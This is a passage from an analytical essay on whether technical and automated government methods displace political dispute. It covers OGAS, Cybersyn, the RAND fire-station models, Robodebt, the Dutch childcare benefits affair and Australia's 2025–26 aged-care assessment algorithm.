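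Saint-Simon himself chose the goal, the production of useful things, assuming that everyone who worked already shared it. He sketched a parliament in which engineers and artists would propose public works, scientists would examine the proposals, and leading industrialists would carry them out and control the budget. He expected quarrels about who should rule to fade, since he saw them as a relic of feudalism. Friedrich Engels credited Saint-Simon with the idea and gave its best-known statement in 1878, predicting that "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things".

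No government tried the scheme. Saint-Simon's followers split in 1831, six years after his death, largely over marriage and the position of women, which technical expertise could not settle. One leader, Prosper Enfantin, turned the movement into a church and went to prison for offending public morals. Some Saint-Simonians did later become administrators, but under Napoleon III, an emperor who had taken power in a coup. Michel Chevalier, who was convicted with Enfantin, negotiated a free-trade treaty with Britain for him.

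Technocracy Inc. was an American movement of the 1930s, led by Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer. In 1932, with nearly a quarter of American workers unemployed, Scott and a group at Columbia University were surveying how much energy industry used. He concluded that machines had made prices obsolete. His movement proposed to measure the energy that went into all goods and services over a period, and to give every adult an equal share of it in certificates. The certificates would expire, and nobody could lend or sell them. Specialists would run each industry and choose a continental director from among themselves, and the public would not vote.

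Scott's circle chose the goal of running North America's factories at full capacity and sharing out the product. The plan would have ended disputes over wages, prices and debt, along with party politics. Planners would learn what to produce from records of what people spent their certificates on. Those records would be a reasonable guide to how many coats and bicycles to make, but planners couldn't use them to determine whether a valley should hold a reservoir or a town.

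The Columbia group broke up in January 1933, after reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his qualifications. The historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), argues that the movement failed largely because it had no believable account of how engineers would come to power. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, meanwhile, offered the unemployed a program they could vote for.

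Neither plan is much evidence about administration, because neither was used to administer anything. But they show that people who agree on a technical method can still quarrel over how to live and who should lead.

### The Soviet network that ministries would not share

The Soviet Union seems a much better place to try government by technical method, since it had a central plan and no opposition parties. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer specialist, urged its leaders to manage the economy by computer. He later proposed that civilian planners share the armed forces' machines, and lost favour for bypassing his superiors. Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and organisms), took up the idea in 1962. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS in its Russian initials, would have linked thousands of local computers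 through regional centres to Moscow. He also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments.

Party leaders set the goal, the economic plan, and Glushkov offered to fulfil it better. He hoped to replace the haggling through which ministries and factories settled who got what. His proposal also became part of a dispute over how far to reform central planning. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) examines how computer specialists, officials and liberal economists promoted, criticised and reshaped such proposals, and stresses how political these seemingly technical plans were.

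The Politburo, the Party's top committee, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970. According to the New East Digital Archive, Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier, had promised Glushkov their support, but neither attended. The finance minister said that machines could already turn the lights in hen houses on and off, and that the country did not need a national network of machines. Baraniuk (2016), in *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start*, reports a rumour that the minister was really worried about losing power to the Central Statistical Agency. Baraniuk writes that the leaders rejected the plan, but the historian Benjamin Peters describes it as "neither fully rejected nor approved" (quoted in Yee, 2017, *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Peters's book of the same name).

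The ministries then computerised anyway, but each built its own system, and these systems could not exchange data. Gerovitch (2015), in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, estimates that about 4 billion documents a year circulated through the economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron. Junior officials distorted the figures they sent upwards, while accurate information circulated locally, like black-market goods.

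Peters blames competition among self-interested administrators. In Hutchings's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he adds that technocratic reformers struggled to fit informal relationships into their models. Yee doubts that Soviet institutions were the main obstacle and instead points to the project's size, since it required rebuilding the whole economy. Cost estimates ran as high as 20 billion roubles, and the project would have needed perhaps 300,000 workers. These explanations are hard to separate because a project that threatened fewer ministries would also have been smaller.

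If Peters is right, OGAS supports Livermore's claim that officials create friction for a central power. But the ministries were protecting their own territory, and their resistance gave ordinary people no say. Oleg Guimaoutdinov, who learned to program in the early 1980s, told Baraniuk about shops full of brown and black shoes that nobody liked. People who disliked the shoes had little power to change the plan, with or without a network. A government can therefore face plenty of internal resistance and almost no contestation by the people it governs.

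### Chile, where the government was democratic

Chile had an elected government, a free press and a strong opposition when it tried something similar. Salvador Allende became president in 1970 with just over a third of the vote and a programme of peaceful socialism. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest companies, and had little experience running them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for advice. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, Medina (2006) describes the system they built, Project Cybersyn, as a way to regulate the nationalised sector and manage the move from capitalism to socialism.

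Allende's government had set the goal of raising production in the industries it had nationalised. Beer objected to bureaucracy, and had earlier imagined a "Liberty Machine" in which expert knowledge, not bureaucratic politics, would guide policy. Cybersyn was not meant to settle whether Chile should be socialist, but its purpose was to make nationalisation work, so nobody could use it without taking a side.

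The design was modest, partly because the team had only one mainframe computer. Factories sent in figures each day by telex, a network for sending typed messages over long distances. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that the software used statistical forecasting to distinguish passing anomalies from the start of a trend. In a 2015 Jacobin essay, *The Cybersyn Revolution*, Medina says each factory sent only ten to twelve indicators. If the software found a problem, the factory had a set time to fix it before the government could step in. Officials would therefore not see most of what happened on the shop floor.

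Beer wanted workers to control the system. In 1972 he proposed that workers rather than engineers build the models of their own factories, since they knew the work best. He and his colleagues designed an operations room with seven chairs, an odd number so that votes could not tie, and large buttons in the armrests for people who had never used a keyboard. The buttons also kept out the women who did the typing. Beer wrote that a keyboard would put a "girl" between the users and the machinery.

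In practice, workers had little to do with the modelling. In *Project Cybersyn*, his notes on Medina's book, Shalizi writes that trained engineers visited the plants and worked out what to measure. The protection for factories was also weaker than the design suggests. When the software flagged a problem, the staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director, so headquarters knew before the factory had a chance to deal with it. Both safeguards depended on how a small staff chose to work, and the staff could abandon them without changing any software. Medina adds in her essay that, under Beer's plan, workers who put their knowledge into software may lose power later if the political situation changes.

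In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike, which grew to include 40,000 drivers and stopped deliveries of food and fuel. The government extended Cybersyn's telex network beyond industry and used it to find open roads, track trucks and send supplies where people needed them most. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive.

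This is the closest any of these projects came to defeating a political challenge, and it complicates the arguments of both sides. A government used administrative technology to withstand people who were trying to stop its programme, as critics of such technology would fear. But the strike was also meant to prepare the way for a coup against an elected president, so defeating it arguably protected political dispute. The government also withstood the strike through people typing messages to one another, not through the forecasting software.

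Flores concluded from the strike that Cybersyn could not deal with inflation, hoarding or the threat of violence, while Beer concluded that cybernetics should be extended to distribution and consumption. Opposition critics called the system a tool of surveillance. During a second strike in August 1973, the network could still locate trucks, but it could not stop people from attacking them. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died that day. The new regime abandoned Cybersyn before anyone could find out whether workers would have gained a real say in it, so the Chilean case shows what Beer intended but provides very little evidence of whether his plan would have worked.

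### Budgets and fire stations

American analysts had more success getting governments to use their methods. They developed programme budgeting at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of military planning. Programme budgeting groups spending by purpose and compares the cost of different ways to achieve each one. Robert McNamara brought it to the Pentagon in 1961, and in 1965 President Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt it. Agencies had to state their goals in measurable terms. Supporters hoped that analysis would replace much of the bargaining over budgets.

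The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that no one could compare spending on different purposes by calculation without first deciding whose values counted. Congress kept voting money under the old headings, agencies produced the new documents alongside the old ones, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. Bargaining over the budget continued, and both sides had more figures to use as Congress acquired its own analysts. In 1974 Congress created the Congressional Budget Office and widened the evaluation role of its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office. GAO dates its recruitment of scientists, actuaries and computer experts to that change.

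New York City hired RAND in 1968, when Mayor John Lindsay was short of money and firefighters were overwhelmed by a surge in alarms. The firefighters' union wanted more companies, and the mayor wanted savings. RAND's analysts could not reliably measure how many lives or buildings a faster response would save, so they used response time as a proxy. Two of them, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, showed that the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company is roughly

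*c* × √(*A*/*n*),

where *A* is the area of a district, *n* is the number of companies free to respond, and *c* is a constant that depends on the street layout.

In a hypothetical example, two districts each cover ten square miles. One has 20 companies because it has many fires, and the other has five. Closing one company raises the average distance from 0.71*c* to 0.73*c* in the first district, and from 1.41*c* to 1.58*c* in the second. The increase is about nine times as large in the second district, so a planner who looks only at distance will close companies where there are many, which is often where there are many fires.

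Suppose that 12 of the first district's 20 companies are usually out fighting fires. Only eight are free, and closing one raises the distance from 1.12*c* to 1.20*c*, about four times the increase in the first calculation. The formula is sound, but its answer depends heavily on whether a planner counts all the companies or only the free ones. Joe Flood, in *The Fires* (2010), reports that the models behind the closures assumed companies were always in their stations, which was far from true in the Bronx. He also reports that officials who disliked a result had analysts rerun it, and that stations near influential people tended to stay open.

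From 1972 the city closed or moved fire companies, many of them in poor neighbourhoods. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), blame the cuts for much of the housing destruction in the South Bronx. But landlords were also abandoning buildings there, a fiscal crisis forced deeper cuts in 1975, and the city would have had to close some stations even without the models, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the models caused.

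The dispute did not end. When the city closed a fire station in the Northside section of Brooklyn in 1975, residents occupied it for more than a year and got it back. But they did not change how the city chose which stations to close, and a neighbourhood that could not spare people for an occupation had no similar remedy. If Flood is right about the influential residents, they hardly needed one. Political pressure still affected the closures, but it helped people who could reach an official privately, while everyone else got an answer that looked technical.

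### Why officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter found that disputes often come before the numbers, the reverse of most cases so far. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when their authority is weak and outsiders are attacking it. His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs, but the Corps had much freedom in how it counted them. When power companies, railways and rival agencies began to challenge its projects, it moved towards uniform rules that it could defend in front of hostile experts. French state engineers also made calculations, but as members of a secure elite they could rely much more on their own judgement.

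Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". It appeals most to unelected officials whom many people distrust. HMRC's search for emigrants fits this pattern, since auditors had criticised the tax authority's losses for years beforehand. A formula can therefore result from dispute, and even be a concession to it.

But the critics who forced an agency to adopt a formula are rarely the only people with a stake in it. A railway company could hire economists to dispute the Corps's estimates, while a farmer whose land would be flooded probably could not. Once an agency agrees to argue in numbers, people who cannot produce their own may find it harder to get a hearing.

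Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification*, trace this history into the present through more than 50 years of GAO reports. They argue that agencies use routine practices to defend their authority and autonomy from outside intervention, and that the adoption of algorithms reveals a shift in what makes that authority legitimate to the state. Their entry *Public Administration*, in Data & Society's *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024), describes an earlier change in expectations, in which Americans of the early 20th century saw administration as the apolitical execution of the legislature's will and only later came to see officials' work as political in its own right.

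Half a century of reports from one institution, GAO, is good evidence of what auditors expect from agencies but much weaker evidence of what citizens accept, and it cannot establish whether an agency is rightfully entitled to decide. GAO also works for Congress, so an agency that adopts an algorithm to satisfy GAO is partly answering to elected politicians. That makes it hard to describe the whole trend as an escape from democratic control.

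Porter's finding also makes erosion harder to measure. If agencies under attack are more likely to automate, comparing automated agencies with others will show more disputes around the automated ones, even if automation suppresses disputes. Comparing the same agency before and after it automates doesn't entirely solve this, because it may automate at the height of a scandal that would have died down anyway.

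### Whether more capable systems would meet the same resistance

Political dispute returned in every project that affected real decisions, although often in a different form. Soviet ministries built rival systems, Congress hired rival analysts, and Brooklyn residents occupied a fire station. Technical methods may still have displaced political dispute in cases that are missing from this record, because historians are drawn to ambitious plans that failed and write few books about formulas that quietly settle arguments.

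Since 1941, one such fixed formula has been used to divide the seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. Congress could not agree on how to divide them after the 1920 census, and did not do so for the rest of the decade. Few voters could name the formula, and politicians and courts now argue mainly about whom the census should count and how. The formula ended the dispute over dividing seats but made the dispute over the census more important, which most people would probably call an improvement.

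Forecasts of how machines would change politics also have a poor record. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries controlled by "self-teaching computers". The Soviet Union never did this, though the idea no longer sounds absurd.

The older systems needed the cooperation of people who could refuse it. Glushkov's network needed ministries to hand over their data, and Cybersyn needed engineers to choose the indicators and drivers to move the goods. Much of the resistance came from people in these kinds of positions. A modern AI system can read an agency's files without each office having to fill in a form, and it can do some of the work of officials who would have objected. A government with such systems might get past obstacles that stopped Glushkov, but the cases from the 1970s can't show how often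 it would succeed.

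## Official inquiries into automated welfare decisions

Official investigators can make officials hand over their emails and explain them under oath, which historians can rarely do. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what happened to an objection after somebody raised it. Like the historical record, they are poor evidence of how often automated welfare decisions go wrong, because governments order inquiries into disasters, not into formulas that worked or bad rules that nobody noticed.

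### Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual figures. In 2015 the government adopted a plan to use those figures to find people it had overpaid since 2010-11. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the Department of Human Services developed the plan and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure. Few people would dispute the stated goal of recovering money from people who had not been entitled to it.

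An example shows what was wrong with the method. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the second half. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (These rates are invented, but the real rules worked in roughly this way.) She reports her income truthfully and receives the right amount. Her employer tells the tax office only that she earned $26,000 that year, so the software divides that total by 26.

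| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged earnings | none claimed | $150 |

The department then bills her for 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but those people seldom move on and off benefit.

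Staff had averaged incomes before 2015, mostly as a last resort after asking employers for pay records. Robodebt's software only applied a fixed formula. The department asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips several years old, and used the average if it got no adequate answer. No longer asking employers let it increase reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

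Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that raising debts in this way would be illegal, but the proposal went ahead without a change in the law. By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting on people who had been charged debts they did not owe. Early in 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, told senior managers that the scheme was wronging people. Livermore hopes officials will object openly in this way, but Taylor's objection had no effect.

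People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members reviewed the facts afresh and could replace the department's decision. On 8 March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that a debt calculated by averaging had no legal basis. He made four more such rulings that year. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), he reasoned that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that an average was too weak to show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

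Other members of the tribunal reached the same result in hundreds of cases, though counts vary. Carney put the number at about 220. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, the minister for government services when the Royal Commission reported, said it had found 424. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* puts the Commission's figure at 431, with another 114 decisions that accepted averaging. The Commission's count deserves more weight than Carney's because it could demand the government's files. By the newspaper's figures, people who got a ruling on averaging won about four times out of five. The Commission also found that the 114 decisions accepting averaging, unlike Carney's decisions, had not considered the law that might make it unlawful.

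None of these losses changed the scheme. A first-tier ruling bound the department only in the case at hand, so it could recalculate one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal heard these appeals in private and did not publish the rulings, so later claimants, their lawyers and reporters could not find them. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the dispute public. Carney told the Commission that during his nearly 40 years of tribunal work, the department had usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. It never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unlawful.

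Some of the failure may have been ordinary neglect. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch admitted she had not read one of the key rulings. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, so a shortage of readers is not a very convincing explanation. But her answer suggests that nobody had the job of noticing when the same objection kept succeeding.

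Few people reached the tribunal. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and the tribunal made about 545 decisions on averaging, equal to roughly 0.14% of the number of people who paid. In the invented example of the heating grant, 5% of refused claimants appealed. Some people in the real case, however, settled their disputes inside the department first.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on Robodebt in April 2017. The report recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients but largely did not address whether the scheme was legal, and ministers quoted it to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman's office. It recommended that department heads be legally required to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

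A federal court case, which the government could not keep private, finally succeeded. Victoria Legal Aid first brought a case for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019, but the department recalculated her debt to zero, leaving little for a judge to decide. It then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The department withdrew most of her debt too, but it had already taken her tax refund, so she could still claim about $92 in interest. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose. On 19 November the department stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and eight days later the government conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

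The government began refunds in 2020 and settled a class action that November. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge who approved the settlement, who held that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by either heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court. In May 2022 a Senate committee report, the Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), called for a royal commission, but government senators dissented. Voters removed that government the same month, and the new one set up the Commission in August.

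Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how the government came to adopt such an unreliable method. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis, and thought the Ombudsman and the tribunal had done almost nothing to hinder it. Several of her 57 recommendations deal with the tribunal. She wanted the department to have a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and wanted the tribunal to publish first-tier social security decisions that matter for law or policy. A sealed chapter of her report referred individuals for investigation. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government released the chapter nearly two and a half years later, once those investigations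 were complete.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the clearest case of an agency treating objections to a rule as a series of individual errors. The software did not faithfully apply the law, which required earnings to be counted fortnight by fortnight. Its income-averaging formula was used to pursue a savings target that could not be met lawfully.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

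Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate, and the tax administration settles the amount after the year ends. For most of the 2010s, it applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000 and the benefit covered 90% of that, or €10,800. If the parents could prove payments of only €11,500, a proportionate correction would have been €450, but the tax administration would have demanded the whole €10,800.

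The rule came from officials' interpretation of a 2005 benefits law. Software had little to do with it, and politics played a larger part. In 2013 Dutch television revealed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits. Members of parliament demanded tougher action against fraud, and the tax administration set up teams that investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to every parent who used them.

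From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a predictive score to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model behind the score was trained on applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials received high-scoring files without any explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

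The score affected which families came under suspicion, while the rule determined what a small mistake cost them. Families who came under suspicion through a tip-off or a fraud team faced the same ruinous bill as those picked by the model, so removing the software would have left much of the injustice in place.

Parents disputed the rule in court and lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held repeatedly that the law required officials to reclaim the full amount. Lower courts mostly followed, and when a few judges tried to reduce the amounts reclaimed, the Council overturned their rulings. These were ordinary legal disputes, with lawyers, hearings and published judgments, but for years each ruling confirmed the rule and made it harder to challenge.

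In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised her superiors that the administration had acted culpably towards parents at one childcare agency and should compensate them. They set her memo aside, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, which also called for compensation, but the administration did not pay it.

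From 2018 the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents, some of which arrived mostly blacked out. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that officials could and should recover a proportionate amount, although the relevant wording of the statute had not changed. The responsible junior minister resigned in December 2019, and parliament added a hardship clause to the law in 2020.

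A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), came out on 17 December and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. Two months later the prime minister's party again won the most seats, so the resignation is weak evidence that voters had punished anyone. The Council of State accepted in a 2021 review of its own record that it had kept to a strict interpretation of the law for too long.

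A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It examined decades of fraud policy, concluded that all three branches of the state had failed, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

Redress has been slow. The government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show larger losses. About 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the agency had recognised more than 40,000. Each applicant has to go through an assessment, so parents harmed by a general rule have ended up in individual disputes with the state again, often over missing paperwork.

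Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch affair opened a dispute over the goal itself. Politicians began to question whether the state should pay childcare money to parents in advance when many would have to repay some of it. In 2021 a new coalition agreed to pay childcare providers directly and cover nearly the whole cost for working parents, whatever their income. Later governments have postponed the change.

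### The aged-care assessment tool

Australia's newest dispute is over how the federal government assesses older people for the nursing, cleaning and similar services it funds to help them stay at home. The new system's designers had a good reason for wanting it. A royal commission on aged care had recommended a single method of assessing what people need, and Mark Butler, the health minister, defended the new method in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Minister Butler doorstop, Canberra* (2026), saying that results had previously varied wildly. An older person with a sympathetic assessor could get much more help than a neighbour in the same condition.

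Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool for aged care replaced assessors' judgement with what the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls a rules-based algorithm. An assessor enters a person's answers to questions about their health, mobility and circumstances. One fixed formula then sets the level of funding, and another rates how urgently the person needs it. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the tool became mandatory in November 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, published in September 2025, had urged agencies to be willing to check automated decisions.

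People soon began to object. By early June 2026 they had made 989 requests for review, against 170 in the whole of 2024-25, which is about ten times as many per month. Officials had finished with 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

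Of the 224 requests that officials clearly decided on the merits, 132 (59%) led to a change. This high rate is a poor guide to how often the tool gets things wrong overall, because people who ask for a review are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't. It is also unclear how many of the changes corrected a wrong answer on the form and how many dealt with a fault in the formula.

The rise in requests could mean that decisions got worse, or that the same disagreements became formal. When assessors had discretion, a daughter who thought her father needed more help could argue with the assessor in person. Now the assessor can agree with her and still be unable to do anything, so she has to write to the department. The earlier arguments left little trace, but a senator can cite 989 written requests. Of all these cases, this one gives the most direct support for the idea that a fixed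 rule can make a dispute easier to see.

In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP, spoke of "robo aged care" in question time, and 21 federal politicians signed an open letter asking for human oversight. In April the ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that critics were annoyed that the office was not investigating the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). On 3 June the government announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to detect how fast they were deteriorating.

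Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the tool's result. The bill would also require the department to explain in each decision notice how it had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, and only the governing Labor Party opposed it.

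The same morning, Sam Rae, the aged care minister, promised a different remedy (Egan 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Under his plan, the officials who sign off assessments could refer difficult cases to the head of the health department, who could use discretion. Rae expected this to help only a small number of people. He also said that Ruston's bill would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times, figures that Egan calls unsubstantiated.

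Even a much smaller figure would be revealing. If letting trained assessors correct mistakes costs billions, then either the assessors would be far too generous or the formula is holding spending well below what they think people need. Both possibilities raise a question about the goal, namely how much home care the country is willing to pay for. Parliament has mostly argued about who should make the final decision in each case, which is easier to campaign on.

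The ombudsman's report, released on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt Commission. One was that agencies should tell people how to ask for a review, explain in plain language what their software does, and publish its algorithms and the rules they apply. The other was that an oversight body should keep watch on such systems and audit what they decide. The department had published information about the funding formula on 6 October, but the ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce the formula's results.

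The investigation did not test whether the formula's results were clinically right, or how often they were wrong. Accounts of earlier testing also differ. Officials had confirmed in a Senate hearing that the algorithm had no live trial before its launch, according to the Nationals' party statement *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*. The department later reported to the ombudsman 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 that had informed changes to the formula. Both accounts may be true, since a department can test a questionnaire without testing the final scoring. The ombudsman noted that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

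The ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which in government responses means it did not agree to carry it out. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both formulas, due to report in the first half of 2027.

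In late November 2026 a Senate committee also called for legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). It wanted a review as well of how much older people pay towards their care, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports. The committee was still asking for the override change, so Ruston's bill had evidently not passed the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

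An override would help people sooner than a review would, but the department might learn less from it. If an assessor corrects a result for someone with motor neurone disease without reporting it, the formula stays the same for the next person. If assessors had to record each change and their reason for it, and somebody counted the reasons, overrides would also serve as an ongoing test of the formula. Rae's escalation route would at least put the difficult cases in one place, but it depends on officials being willing to trouble the head of their department, and it works only for cases that somebody already regards as exceptional.

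### Australian law since Robodebt

The Robodebt Commission recommended that the Australian government consider one legal framework for automation across all its services, not that it stop automating. The Attorney-General's Department asked the public for views on such a framework in November 2024, the same month as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024). A year later the aged-care tool went into compulsory use without the override. The ombudsman who examined the tool in 2026 still measured it against the Commission's recommendations.

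In August 2026 the Senate debated a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the bill would probably pass that week with the opposition Coalition's support. The bill largely kept to cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years. In *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, Weisenberger (2026) argued that taking humans out and leaving care to an algorithm would damage people's lives. When a journalist asked Butler for an assurance that the mistakes in aged care would not happen again, he pointed to the planned escalation route and the case for consistent assessments.

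Critics of the disability bill could openly dispute its goal before it became law, and they appear to have had too few votes to stop it. Its passage therefore didn't weaken political dispute. Dispute could weaken later if people who think the cuts went too far can challenge only whether an assessor filled in a form correctly.

The Coalition ran Robodebt and now wants humans to have the last word in aged care, while Labor set up the Royal Commission and now defends the formula. It is useful to have somebody in parliament with a reason to take up these complaints, even if politicians object to automation only when they are in opposition.

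### How long it took to change the rule

In each case, someone won, or should have won, a dispute over a single decision long before the government changed the rule. HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit is a useful comparison because the rule there changed very quickly.

| Case | Dispute over the rule becomes public | Rule changes | Time taken | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | December 2016 | November 2019 | Nearly three years | Unchanged |
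| Dutch childcare benefits | August 2017 | October 2019 | Just over two years | Replacement agreed, then postponed |
| Aged-care tool | February 2026 | January 2027, if the review route opens on time | About 11 months | Independent review due in 2027 |
| HMRC Child Benefit | October 2025 | October to November 2025 | Weeks | Unchanged |

The starting dates are debatable. Robodebt took almost five years counting from the lawyers' advice in 2014, and Dutch parents had been losing in court for years before the National Ombudsman took an interest. The January 2027 route would also be an exception to the aged-care formula, which would remain in place.

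This record can be read as showing that political dispute worked, but late. Courts, reporters, ombudsmen and elected politicians ended the Robodebt averaging and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule. The later Australian dispute has moved faster, perhaps because people had learned from Robodebt what to look for. It may also have moved faster because it affects older Australians, who have families who vote and complain and whom nobody suspects of fraud, whereas Robodebt and the Dutch tax administration treated their targets as probable cheats. The government also lacked the votes to stop Ruston's bill in the Senate.

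In Robodebt, the department caused the delay through its own choices. It chose not to appeal, withdrew most of the debts of people who went to court, and misled the ombudsman. In the Netherlands, officials suppressed Palmen's memo. The Dutch judges, by contrast, heard the objection properly and sincerely thought that the law gave them no choice.

Delay of this kind does not require software, since Dutch officials enforced the harshest rule in these cases largely by hand. In Robodebt, automation made lost appeals less of an obstacle to the department. At 20,000 reviews a week, the department could start 431 new ones in about an hour of a normal working week, so it could lose every appeal that anyone was likely to bring and still continue. The same losses would have been much harder to absorb at the old rate of 20,000 a year. But automation also made the injustice large enough that people eventually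 noticed it. At the old rate, averaging produced so few bad debts that it went on for years without a public dispute.

The speed of change seems to depend more on money than on software. HMRC could restore its payroll check and still expect broadly the same savings, so it gave way within weeks. Robodebt could not work without averaging, because asking employers for payslips would have taken too much staff time to produce the promised savings. If Rae's estimate is roughly right, an override would cost more than Robodebt recovered. Four cases cannot establish a general law, but they suggest that a government gives up a rule easily when its goal does not depend on it. Otherwise, people who challenge the rule are also challenging the goal, and an appeal about one person's debt or care is poorly suited to that.

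## Field studies of predictive policing and of the campaigns against it

A family whose benefit stops gets a letter and can appeal, but police forecasts rarely lead to a letter. If software sends a patrol car down a street more often, residents may notice the car but have no decision to appeal. People who object have therefore mostly had to dispute the rule or the goal from the start.

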